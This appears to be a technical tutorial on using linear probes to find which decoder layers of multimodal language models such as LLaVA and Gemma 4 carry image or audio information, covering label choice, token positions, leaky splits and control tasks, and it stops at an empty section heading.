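# Using layer-wise probes to find which decoder layers of a multimodal language model carry cross-modal information

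## What is being located, and how a probe reads a layer

A multimodal language model accepts images or sound along with text and answers in text. Most of its computation happens in a stack of decoder layers that run one after another, each made of an attention step and a feed-forward network. Layer-wise probing is used to find how deep in that stack a given piece of information appears.

Suppose LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with 32 decoder layers, receives a photograph of a red car and the question "What colour is the car?" Before the first layer runs, the vectors for the question's words contain nothing about the photograph. After the last layer, the vector at a text position yields the word "red". Unless the model guessed, information about the colour moved from image to text somewhere in between, and researchers want to find the first layer at which the text positions carry it. They train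 a small classifier, called a probe, on the vectors at each layer and plot its score against depth, which gives a layer profile.

### The parts of the model

The usual design has an encoder, a connector and a decoder. The encoder turns an image into a list of vectors, roughly one for each patch. The connector maps those vectors into the space where the language model keeps its word embeddings, and the decoder then processes image vectors and word vectors as one sequence. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaVA-1.5 as the minimal case. Its encoder is CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures. Its connector has two layers, and its decoder is the language model Vicuna. The developers first trained the connector alone on 558,000 image-text pairs, then trained the connector and decoder together on 665,000 instruction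 examples, keeping the encoder fixed throughout.

The image has already passed through the encoder and connector by layer 0, the name for the input embeddings before any decoder layer has run. If a probe can read "red" at the image positions at layer 0, the encoder and connector made it readable. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, B. S. et al., 2026) raises the same problem for speech models with an encoder, where probing the decoder alone cannot show which of the two turned raw acoustics into speech sounds.

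Some recent models drop the encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family that includes both designs. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has a vision encoder of 550 million parameters, and the 12-billion-parameter version has none. The smaller model cuts a picture into squares of 48 by 48 pixels, multiplies each by a single large matrix and adds a code for its position. It also cuts sound into 40-millisecond chunks of 640 samples and projects those directly. Its 48 decoder layers do all the remaining processing.

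A model without a separate encoder still has to do the encoder's work. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the same recordings through Gemma 4 12B with different accompanying text and pictures. These differences barely affected the vectors at the audio positions before about layer 12. They conclude that the early layers behave like a built-in encoder. Layer 10 in this model is therefore probably at a different stage of processing from layer 10 in LLaVA, so layer numbers can't be compared directly between the two designs.

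Llama-3.2-Vision-90B keeps its image vectors out of the sequence. Palacios and colleagues describe extra cross-attention layers after every fourth ordinary block, through which the text positions attend to the encoder's output. This decoder therefore has no image positions to probe, and image content can enter only at those depths.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

A token is one unit of input, such as a piece of a word, a patch of an image or a slice of sound. Each token has a position in the sequence, and the vector at that position after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. In Gemma 4 12B, a hidden state is a list of 3,840 numbers.

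Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the update that a decoder layer makes as

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of that layer's attention step and $f_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its feed-forward network. (The formula leaves out normalisation, which rescales the vectors.) The important thing is the plus signs. A layer adds to what was there and does not start afresh. Applying the formula over and over gives

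$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( a_i^{k} + f_i^{k} \right)$$

so a hidden state is the original embedding plus everything that every layer so far has written at that position. This running sum is the residual stream. If layer 5 writes the car's colour at some position, the colour can sit there and remain readable at layer 20, even if none of the fifteen layers after it did anything with it. It goes away only when later additions cancel it or bury it.

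In a standard decoder-only model, the feed-forward network processes each position separately, so only attention can move information between positions. If information about the car's colour appears at the word "car" in the question, attention carried it there from the image positions, either directly or through other tokens. Zhang and colleagues use this fact in a technique called attention knockout, in which they block attention between chosen tokens at chosen layers and check whether the answer gets worse.

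Attention in these models is also causal, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. LLaVA puts the image before the question, so the question positions can take in image content, but the image positions contain no information about the question at any layer. Harwath and colleagues note that Gemma 4 12B's standard layout puts text first, then images, then audio. A probe trained to read the car's colour from those leading text positions would fail at all 48 layers, only because the text comes before the image.

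The attention-only rule has at least one exception, Inkling, an encoder-free model from Thinking Machines Lab. According to Raschka's notes on its architecture, every decoder layer contains four short convolutions, each mixing a token with the three before it. Information can therefore move a few positions across the border between image and text without going through attention, which matters when probing tokens close to that border.

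### What a probe does

A linear probe is about as simple as a classifier gets. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard form:

$$\hat{y} = g(W h^{\ell} + b)$$

The probe takes the hidden state $h^{\ell}$ and outputs a predicted label $\hat{y}$. $W$ is a table of learned weights with one row for each possible label, $b$ is a learned constant for each label, and $g$ turns the resulting scores into probabilities. With ten car colours, the probe computes ten weighted sums of the same hidden state, adds each colour's constant, and predicts the colour with the highest score. Rahul and colleagues trained probes to classify 57 speech sounds from hidden states of 3,840 numbers. Each probe has 57 × 3,840 = 218,880 weights plus 57 constants, compared with about 12 billion parameters in the model they probed.

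Those 12 billion weights stay frozen while the probe is trained. The researcher runs the model on labelled examples, saves the hidden states, and adjusts only $W$ and $b$. If the model's weights could change, training might add the colour information to the layer, and a good score would not show that the information was there before.

Researchers keep the probe linear because a large, flexible classifier might compute the label itself from information scattered across the hidden state, and its accuracy would then reflect the classifier more than the layer. Even a linear probe can fit arbitrary labels to some extent, so they also run control tasks with randomised labels.

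*How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (2025) gives a clear example of the procedure. The experimenters showed a frozen model pictures of dogs with a fixed question and trained a linear probe to predict the breed from the last token's hidden state at layer *k*. They then tested the same probe on new pictures, with the question reworded or negated, and repeated the process for every decoder layer. Probing is hard to scale across many concepts and models because it needs labelled data and a separately trained classifier, as Lin, Basu and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025).

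### Four meanings of "cross-modal information"

People use this phrase for at least four different things, and their layer profiles can look nothing alike.

Modality identity, meaning whether a token came from an image, sound or text, is very easy to read. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) trained a linear probe to separate image tokens from caption tokens at the embedding layer. It scored 100% in cross-validation on every model and dataset they tested. These tokens had not yet passed through any decoder layer, so a profile of modality identity can start at its maximum without showing when the car's colour reaches the question.

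The car example is about transferred content, meaning facts about the image or sound that a probe can read at text positions. Whether a probe can read the same fact at image positions is a separate question. *LatentLens* (2026) looks at which words have representations closest to those of image tokens. Colour words make up about 5–6% of these neighbours in early layers and about 3% in later ones. This drop could equally mean that colour information moved to text positions or that it faded without being transferred, and the measurement can't distinguish the two because it covers only image positions.

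Another property to measure is the similarity between image and text representations. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) compares the average image token with the average text token at each layer of a very large model, using 18 photographs. The two averages start out nearly at right angles and become more similar with depth, reaching half of the total increase by layer 12. At layer 77 the two groups of tokens have started to overlap but are still largely separable, so a token's modality remains mostly readable despite the increased similarity.

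Palacios and colleagues measure similarity between whole inputs instead. They give a model the same question with a picture and then with a caption in its place, and compare the hidden states of the last token. For each picture prompt, they find the nearest neighbour among the other picture prompts, then check how that neighbour ranks by distance when both prompts are replaced by their caption versions. They average the ranks and scale the result so that 1 means the picture and caption vectors are arranged in unrelated ways and values near 0 mean the arrangements agree. Two sets of vectors can agree by this measure even if they lie in quite different parts of the space.

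The last meaning is information that needs both inputs together. Suppose the questions vary ("Is the car red?", "Is the car blue?") and the answers are balanced, so that yes and no are equally common for every question and for every car. The picture alone then gives no help in predicting the answer, and neither does the question alone. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, call this part synergy, and split what a layer reveals about the answer $Y$ into four terms:

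$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

$X_V$ and $X_L$ are the averaged hidden states at the image positions and at the question positions. $R$ is the information found in both, $U_V$ is the information only in $X_V$, $U_L$ is the information only in $X_L$, and $S$ is the synergy. In two LLaVA models, $S$ was estimated at below 2% at the final layer and $U_L$ at roughly 82%.

Models can combine the picture and the question and still produce this result, because the two sources in the formula are sets of hidden states, not the original inputs. Once attention has carried the car's colour to the question positions, those positions can hold the finished answer by themselves, and the formula counts that answer as language-only. A question that nobody could answer without seeing the picture can therefore still show almost no synergy in the top layers.

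### Decodable, computed, used

Three claims about a layer are easy to confuse. The layers are like clerks at a row of desks who pass along an insurance file, and each clerk can add a sheet.

A fact is decodable at a layer if a probe of a stated kind can read it from the hidden states there. A successful probe shows only that the fact is decodable at that layer.

A layer computes a fact if it adds that fact to the hidden state rather than just carrying it through from an earlier layer. For example, the hidden state at layer five may contain a fact because layer two derived it from other information and wrote it there.

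The model uses a fact at a layer if removing or changing the fact there changes the output. Desk nine sets the payout by age, so erasing the age as the folder leaves desk five changes the payout. Erasing it after desk nine does not affect the payout, no matter how legible the age was.

### What the layer number is for

The claim a probing result needs to support depends on how the result will be used. Someone building a detector, such as a monitor that flags certain content from the model's hidden states, needs a layer where the content is decodable, whether or not the model uses it there. Barez and colleagues note that for probes, localisation usually just means finding the layer or token position that works best.

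Fine-tuning is more demanding, since it requires finding the layers where further training improves performance. Palacios and colleagues trained only the connector and the seventh to seventeenth of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 decoder layers. They kept 98.9% of the performance of full fine-tuning and cut training time by 14%. When they trained the other 21 layers instead, they kept 93.7%.

Pruning discards image tokens partway up the stack to save computation. The savings can be large, because a single picture may take up as many as 1,120 positions in Gemma 4. Whether the tokens can be discarded depends on whether the remaining layers use them. Palacios and colleagues removed the image from five layers at a time in three models, and found that removing it at the very end of the stack did not affect performance, while removing it nearer the middle reduced performance the most. A probe might still decode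 "red" from the image positions in the last few layers, but that would not be a reason to keep them.

Layer numbers can also help explain an error. *VisLens* (2026) describes a model that, when asked for the colour of a person's pants, replied that there was no person in the picture. The researchers applied a learned map from early hidden states to the model's output vocabulary, and around the relevant region it produced "pants", "shorts", "trousers" and "black". The encoder had evidently detected the pants, so the error arose later in the model. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) examines a different failure in models that process both video and sound. Blocking the visual pathway in the deep layers restored some of the models' ability to understand the audio, which means the models were using visual information in those layers and it was impairing their audio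 understanding.

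## Choosing what the probe predicts and which tokens it reads

The label a probe predicts and the token positions it reads can determine the shape of its layer profile before training. Probe accuracy can stay near 100% from layer 0 onwards with one label, or at 50% with another label read from the wrong positions. Neither flat profile helps to find the depth at which information crosses from image to text.

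### Modality identity starts at its ceiling

Modality identity is the easiest label to collect, because the researcher already knows which positions hold image patches and which hold words. But Hua and colleagues showed that a probe can already predict it at layer 0. They took 200 image-caption pairs from a dataset, sampled the embeddings of one image token and one caption token from each pair, and evaluated the probe with three-fold cross-validation. Its accuracy on held-out vectors averaged 0.999 across 16 combinations of model and dataset.

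When Hua and colleagues shuffled the labels as a control, held-out accuracy dropped to 0.491, about chance, so the probe had detected a real difference.

The paper also measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The average was 0.21 between tokens of the same modality and 0.02 between tokens of different modalities. The difference is unsurprising because image tokens come from an encoder and connector, while caption tokens come from the language model's own table of word embeddings.

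A profile that starts at 0.999 has almost no room to rise, and the label doesn't necessarily become harder to predict in later layers. *MoDES* (2025), a study of models that route each token through only some of their feed-forward networks, found a consistent gap between text and image tokens across all layers.

A probe score near the ceiling can also hide processing that takes place. Hua and colleagues gave models an image with a mismatched caption and asked for the content of one or the other. When they deleted the marker tokens around the two inputs, the models' ability to pick out the caption fell to near chance. They then left the markers out but restored the hidden states that the image and caption tokens had acquired in a normal run. In two of three models, selectivity for the caption recovered to around 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always reporting the requested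 source. The decoder layers had evidently copied information from the markers into the content tokens, which a modality probe already at 0.999 would not have shown.

Models that tokenize every modality with a single shared tokenizer may be an exception. *Mind the Gap No More* (2026) proves that the expected gap at layer 0 is positive in designs with separate encoders and shrinks to zero in a shared-tokenizer design as the vocabularies grow. The proof does not cover probe accuracy, so anyone using this label on such a model still has to check layer 0 first.

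### Labels that leave room for a rise

The car's colour is a better label, provided the probe reads the question's tokens. In the early layers the probe can predict the colour only from the question's wording, and any improvement in later layers has to come from the picture.

A label can also describe what the model goes on to do. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, showed models a grid of cards with costs, weights and colours, and asked for a set of cards that satisfied several constraints. They read the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model answered, and trained two kinds of probe on it. One predicts whether a given card belongs to the correct set, and the other predicts whether the model's answer will be valid. A model may represent part of the solution and still answer wrongly, so a layer profile for the first label doesn't show where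 the model succeeds or fails.

*Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen et al., 2026) used a label of the second kind to study models that take images, sound and text together. Each of its 8,000 samples contains three conflicting claims, for example a photograph of a dog, a recording of a cat and a sentence about a sheep. The image and the sound could each be direct evidence or a statement in words, such as a picture of a written sentence or a synthetic voice. A separate language model labelled each answer with the source or sources it matched. Its labels agreed with the researchers' own on 97.1% of the 800 answers they checked.

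They then trained three probes per layer on the last prompt token. Each probe predicted whether the answer would draw on one of the three inputs: the image, the sound or the text. They scored the probes by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative examples, so a probe that always predicts the more common label scores 50%. Most probes beat chance within the first two layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the probes came close to their final accuracy within the first few layers, while in Gemma 4 E4B accuracy grew with depth and peaked in the middle-to-late layers. The image probe reached about 80% in Qwen when the image was a real photograph.

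The layer 2 result does not establish that the model picks a source there. The samples cover animals, emotions, environments and musical instruments, and if a model follows the picture more often for animals than for emotions, a probe can beat chance by detecting the topic of the question. Combinations of answers also repeat across samples. Six animals give only 120 ways to assign a different animal to each of the three sources, and each condition has 500 animal samples, so a random split puts the same combinations in both the training and the test set. Holding out whole combinations and checking how well the topic alone predicts the label would make the layer 2 result much stronger.

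A simpler possible explanation for the weak audio results is that the probe had very few positive examples to learn from. With a real photograph and a real recording, Gemma's answer followed the sound alone in only 0.9% of cases, or about 18 of 2,000 samples. The probe's accuracy near 50% is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states lack the information.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) uses a probe to predict whether a model has received the video frames it needs to answer the current question. An example is labelled "ready" when the frames contain the evidence marked in the dataset's timestamps, and "not ready" when they contain none of it. These labels don't depend on the model's behaviour, and in one set of 4,800 examples the probe could still predict them when the model answered wrongly.

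They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ready example scores higher than a randomly chosen unready one, so 0.5 is chance. At the last prompt token, layer 0 gives exactly 0.500 because the token and its embedding are the same whichever frames the model receives, so the researchers don't count this result as evidence. On one shared set of video clips, AUROC peaked between 0.5 and 0.8 of the model's depth in all seven models they tested, with peak values from 0.733 to 0.905.

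Ben-Ami and colleagues designed their test so that the probe has to use the video and the question together. They took two questions about one video and two windows of footage, each containing the evidence for only one of the questions. Each window is therefore labelled ready when paired with one question and not ready when paired with the other, so anything computed from the footage alone, such as brightness or motion, scores exactly 0.5. The probe scored 0.727 across 1,208 such groups. Changing only the question, with identical frames, reversed the probe's ranking in 66.1% of cases, so the signal is real but far from complete.

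### Which positions to read

Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) show how much the token position matters in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*. They gave three models an image followed by a yes/no question, such as "Is the background black?" or "Is the red boxed region a title?" At each layer, they trained four linear probes to predict the correct answer. The first read the average of the image tokens, the second the average of the question tokens, the third the average of all tokens, and the fourth only the last token.

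Accuracy on the image tokens stayed close to 50% across most models and tasks. Accuracy on the question tokens was high in early layers and often fell near the end. The average of all tokens worked well for some tasks and poorly for others. The last token usually started low, improved in sudden jumps, and ended with the highest accuracy of the four. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the jumps came at around layers 13 and 44. With the same model, pictures and labels, a researcher who probed only the last token might therefore place the answer in much later layers than one who probed only the question tokens.

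The result for image tokens follows from causal attention. Each layer works only from hidden states that already exclude later tokens, so the restriction holds all the way up the stack:

$$h_i^{\ell} = F_i^{\ell}(x_1, \ldots, x_i)$$

Here $x_1, \ldots, x_i$ are the input tokens up to position $i$, and $F_i^{\ell}$ stands for everything the first $\ell$ layers do to them. If $i$ is an image position and the question comes afterwards, no word of the question appears on the right-hand side. Now suppose that the answer $Y$ is yes for half the questions about each picture. Then

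$$P(Y = \text{yes} \mid h_i^{\ell}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

at every image position and every layer, and no probe of any kind can beat 50% on average. Kawasaki and colleagues offer the order of image and question as one possible explanation of their result, alongside the averaging. When the answers are balanced within each picture, the order is enough by itself.

Whether image or video tokens can carry information about the question depends on the prompt and the architecture. MMDuet, a streaming video model, puts the question first, so its video tokens can attend to it. PaliGemma allows attention in both directions across the image and the prompt, so its image tokens can also attend to the question. A quick check is to run one picture with two different questions and compare the hidden states at the image positions. If they match apart from rounding error, the question does not affect them.

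Image tokens may still contain visual facts. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) makes the same causal argument, so it uses a label that doesn't depend on the question: whether the image tokens covering a particular object support its true colour, material or shape. The method converts each image token into a ranking of vocabulary words and checks whether, say, "yellow" ranks above the other colours. A small classifier then combines the scores from all layers. Together with a second probe for the object itself, it reached AUROCs of 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The layer at which visual evidence becomes accessible depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

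Veikherman and colleagues also read only the tokens inside the object's bounding box. Averaging over a whole image can dilute the information from a small object. If a car covers 20 of the 1,120 positions that Gemma 4 may use for one image, it contributes less than 2% of the average.

Probe accuracy at image positions may be fairly flat across layers. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that image representations stay largely the same across layers while text representations keep changing. A flat profile for colour at image positions therefore does not show at which layer colour information reaches the text positions.

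The best text positions to probe are also not obvious. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that blocked text tokens one at a time. Image information flowed directly only to the final token and the role tokens, which mark whose turn it is in the conversation. A car's colour may therefore not go directly to the word "car", and an average over the question's words could miss most of the image information. It makes sense to probe the role tokens, the object's name and the last token separately before averaging anything.

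### Shortcuts to remove

A probe uses whatever predicts the label, including cues the researcher didn't intend. The most basic is position in the sequence. If images always come first, a probe for modality can succeed by telling early tokens from late ones. Presenting both orders removes that cue. When the probe tests whether image content has transferred to text tokens, the image should come first for every label, because text can't receive anything from an image that comes after it.

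Input order can also change the label. Piao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni on images and sounds that both contained claims in words. Its answers followed the image alone 12.2% of the time when the image came first and 44.0% when it came last. A probe trained on mixed orders could therefore predict the answer's source partly from the order.

A probe can also use location within the picture as a clue. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) identifies directions in the hidden states of image tokens that respond to a patch's position in the image. If the blue things in a dataset are mostly sky, a probe can learn "top of the picture" instead of "blue". Varying where each colour appears fixes this.

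Marker tokens, such as those that open and close an image, completely reveal the modality. Excluding them from the tokens the probe reads doesn't solve the problem, because the restoration experiment showed that their information spreads into the content tokens. The markers have to be removed from the input or replaced with neutral ones that are the same for both inputs. Hua and colleagues tried made-up labels such as "Dax" and "Wug", but if each label were always paired with the same modality, a probe could still use the labels to identify the modality.

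A probe that predicts whether the whole prompt contained a picture or a caption can use sequence length as a clue, because images take up many more tokens than the text they replace (*TokenSwap*, 2026). In that study's tests, longer input by itself changed the models' accuracy by no more than one percentage point, but a probe could still detect the difference in length. Padding the text version to the same length is safer. Another control from the same study replaces words with pictures of those words, which changes the modality while keeping the content.

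A probe can also distinguish image tokens from text tokens by the norm (length) of their hidden states. *HiViS* (2025) reports that image tokens have larger norms in early layers. Scaling every hidden state to length 1 before training removes this difference, which would also make the probe's weights harder to interpret.

A question's wording can also reveal its answer in ways that are harder to spot. Kawasaki and colleagues took the wrong answers for their word-recognition task from the misreadings of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so a question might ask whether the text in the image is "Spencerlan" when it is "Spencerian". A probe that can tell a real word from a misspelt one may not need the image. They also kept only the samples that the small model got wrong, which removed 78% of the data. The correct answer to each remaining yes/no question is therefore the opposite of the small model's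 answer. If the small model tended to answer "yes" to certain phrasings, those phrasings now predict "no", even if the dataset has equal numbers of each answer overall.

This could explain some of the high early accuracy at the question tokens. Kawasaki and colleagues suggest that these tokens preserve information from the question, but the question alone can't raise accuracy above 50% unless its wording hints at the answer. Training the same probe on the question tokens at layer 0 would measure the effect of the wording directly, since those tokens contain no image information yet.

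Ben-Ami and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by pasting objects in unusual colours into cooking videos, so that a model couldn't work out the colour from the object's name. They also asked about objects that never appeared. Reading the last prompt token, before the model generates anything, prevents another leak, because once the model starts answering, the words of its answer become part of its input.

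Their study shows how sampling can create a shortcut. When they drew all the "not ready" clips from before the evidence appeared, elapsed time alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.950. Drawing them from both before and after reduced this to 0.527, while the probe's score fell only from 0.919 to 0.874. Before running a model, they now calculate how well each visible property of the input predicts the label. They redesign the sample if the AUROC is too far from 0.5 in either direction, because a property that scores 0.428 leaks as much about the label as one that scores 0.572.

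The table below assumes that the image or video comes before the question and that the researcher has removed these shortcuts.

| Question | Label | Position to read | What a peak would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this token come from an image or from text? | Modality identity | Image and text content tokens | Very little, because accuracy is usually at its maximum at layer 0 |
| Do the image tokens carry the car's colour? | The car's colour | Image tokens covering the car | The colour is easiest to read there; the encoder may have supplied it before layer 0 |
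| Has the colour reached the text? | The car's colour, with wording that gives no hint | Question tokens, role tokens or last prompt token | The transferred colour is easiest to read there; the first rise is a better guide to when it arrived |
| Has the model combined the picture with the question? | The correct yes/no answer, balanced for every picture and every question | Last prompt token | The combined result is easiest to read there, though an earlier layer or position may have produced it |
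| Which source will the answer follow? | The source that the model's answer matches when inputs conflict | Last prompt token | The coming choice is most predictable there, which doesn't show that the model makes it there |
| Has the model received the evidence it needs? | Ready or not ready, from timestamps | Last prompt token | The match between the question and the footage is easiest to read there |

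## Fitting one probe per layer and reading the accuracy curve

After choosing a label and a token position, a researcher fits the same kind of probe at every layer and plots its accuracy against depth. Fitting the probes is easier than making sure that a difference in accuracy between two layers comes from their hidden states and not from a leaky train-test split, a badly chosen probe setting or chance.

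### The procedure

1. Run the frozen model on every example and save the hidden state at the chosen position, for layer 0 and for every layer after it.
2. Divide the examples into training, validation and test sets by image, speaker or video, never by token. Use the same division at every layer.
3. At each layer, compute the mean and standard deviation of every dimension on the training set, and use those numbers to standardise all three sets.
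4. At each layer, fit a logistic regression with several penalty strengths and keep the one that works best on the validation set.
5. Choose the peak layer by its validation score.
6. Report the test score of that layer, and show the whole test curve beside it.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with several random seeds, and report the spread.

A mistake in the first step makes later results unreliable. Rahul and colleagues stopped their run if the number of audio tokens didn't match the number expected from the recording's length, because a miscount would shift the labels. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a pipeline that accidentally inserted the start-of-sequence marker twice for Mistral-7B. With this error, the probe scored an AUROC of 0.534, about chance. Correcting the input changed both the score and the choice of layer.

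The regression in step 4 finds the weights $W$ and constants $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid h_i^{\ell}) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The first term grows when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label $y_i$, and the second grows with the size of the weights. A larger $\lambda$ makes the probe simpler. Each hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so with a few hundred photographs and no penalty, a probe can fit the training labels perfectly and still do badly on new photographs. Standardising comes first because a dimension with very large values needs only a tiny weight and would otherwise be penalised very little.

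The best $\lambda$ can differ between layers, so using a single value may make the layers it suits look better than the others. Choosing $\lambda$ takes little extra work. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) tried three values on a tenth of the training images, then refitted the probe on all 50,000 with the best one.

The seeds in step 7 have to change the split. Logistic regression has a single best solution, so refitting it on the same data gives the same result, and the zero spread across seeds would look like perfect precision.

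### Splits that leak

Tokens from one photograph resemble each other, so if they are split between the training and test sets, a probe can recognise the photograph and recall its label. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measured a similar leak on a dataset with several questions about each scientist. A small neural-network probe on a Llama model reached an AUROC of 0.904 when the split ignored who the question was about, and 0.765 when it kept all questions about a scientist in the same set. A different detection method on the same model dropped by only 0.009, so the inflation probably depends on how easily the method can memorise people.

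A leak can also push accuracy below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* used examples that came in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. A random split put one example of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, and the probe gave the test example its partner's label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, and it rose to 0.56 when the split kept each pair together. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports that the same mistake inflated one probe's accuracy to 84.5% and pushed another's down to 21.75%.

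The car example has pairs like this too. "Is the car red?" and "Is the car blue?" have opposite answers for the same photograph, so both questions must go in the same set. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) similarly kept the clean and altered versions of each image in one fold.

Some labels make a clean train-test split impossible. Rahul and colleagues couldn't hold out speakers because their probe's task was to name the speaker. Their 99.7% accuracy at layer 6 therefore measures how well the probe distinguishes voices it was trained on, not new ones.

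### Choosing the peak without looking at the test set

A 32-layer model gives 33 scores, counting layer 0, and the highest is partly good luck. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured how much luck contributes, using models of electrical recordings from the brain. In this report's notation, with $A_\ell$ for the score at layer $\ell$, they compared

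$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell} A_{\ell}^{\text{val}}, \qquad \pi = \max_{\ell} A_{\ell}^{\text{test}} - A_{\hat{\ell}}^{\text{test}}$$

Here $\hat{\ell}$ is the layer with the best validation score, and $\pi$ is how much higher the reported peak would have been if the layer had been picked on test data. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, $\pi$ averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In nine combinations, the intermediate layer picked on test data seemed to beat the output layer, but the one picked on validation data did worse than the output layer.

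Other studies find little inflation from choosing the best layer on test data. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports 0.010 or less. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the best three layers of each model differ by less than 0.015, so choosing the wrong one of the three makes little difference. These results are compatible with those of Jeon and colleagues because the inflation depends on how noisy the scores are, and one of the Jeon datasets had only 159 test windows, from four people.

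When there are too few examples for three separate sets, nested cross-validation is the usual method. An inner loop chooses the layer and penalty using only the training part of each fold, and an outer loop scores the result on the held-out part. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that the final score then describes the whole selection procedure, not one layer fixed in advance.

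Choosing the best token position on test data causes the same problem. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) probed diagrams patch by patch, took the best patch in each layer on the test data, and counted any score above chance as a success. For two-way labels, each test set had 200 images. If 100 patches each guessed independently, the best would score about 0.59 on average. Real patches are not independent, so the bias is probably smaller, but averaging over test sets doesn't remove it because they took the maximum first. The bias matters most near the threshold, where some of their encoder scores for relations between nodes stayed.

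### Control tasks, shuffled labels and untrained models

A probe may score highly by memorising its examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to label parts of speech using ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its word embeddings. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising the word and remembering its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

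A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. Adding one hidden layer raised the real-task score by only 0.1 points, to 97.3%, but raised the control score to 92.8% because the larger probe was far better at memorising. Selectivity fell to 4.5 points.

Ranking two layers by the margin between probe accuracy and control-task accuracy can reverse their ranking by probe accuracy alone. For example, if a probe scores 0.97 at layer 10 and 0.92 on the control task, but 0.93 and 0.60 at layer 20, then layer 10 has the higher accuracy but layer 20 has the larger margin (0.33 versus 0.05).

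| Layer | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Layer 10 has the higher accuracy, but layer 20 has a much larger margin. Hewitt and Liang found a milder reversal in ELMo, where the first layer had the higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%) and the second had the higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the embeddings, and that the probe relied on it there.

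A small margin doesn't show that the layer lacks the label, because layer 10 might carry the car's colour and also make each car easy to recognise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the related objection that the control assumes the hidden states don't contain the random labels, even though they contain word identity, which determines those labels. The margin is best treated as a warning that the probe may be memorising. A more direct test is to hold out whole identities, such as particular car models, from training, since memorised labels won't help the probe classify them.

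In the car example, a control task could assign each car model a random colour and use it for every photograph of that model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts this idea to a probe that might exploit a token's position in a chain of reasoning. One control assigns each position a fixed random label. Another shuffles the real labels among tokens at the same position, so position does not help explain any difference from the real probe. Both controls use the penalty chosen for the real probe, which keeps the comparison fair.

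Shuffling all the labels is a weaker control. It removes any link between input and label, so accuracy on new examples falls to chance however well the probe memorises. In *CARD* (2026), probes on vision-language models scored 47.4–52.0% with shuffled labels and 91.6–100% with true ones. *To See or To Please* (2026) found no layer above 0.53 with shuffled labels in three such models. This control shows the chance level and would reveal a scoring bug, but it can't rule out memorisation.

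Fitting the same probes to an untrained copy of the model, with random weights, tests whether training produced the curve. Jeon and colleagues did this, and on sleep recordings the untrained copy scored at least as high as the trained one for three of six models. On a test of imagined movement, an early stage of one model scored 0.202 higher than the output, but the untrained copy followed the same curve, so the peak came from the architecture. Two untrained copies of one network differed by 0.030 on average, so a comparison needs more than one.

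In LLaVA, it makes sense to randomise only the decoder and keep the trained encoder and connector. Random attention can still mix image vectors into the text positions, so the car's colour may be partly readable there even if the decoder is untrained. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, similarly randomised everything above the embeddings in ELMo. The random layers all gave the same result, while the trained layers differed from each other.

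A classifier trained on simple features of the input can be harder to beat than either of these baselines. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), probes consistently beat the shuffled-label baseline, but in some models and layers they did not beat a classifier that used only the words of the text. The equivalent for the car is a classifier trained on the average pixel colour.

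### Linear or larger probes

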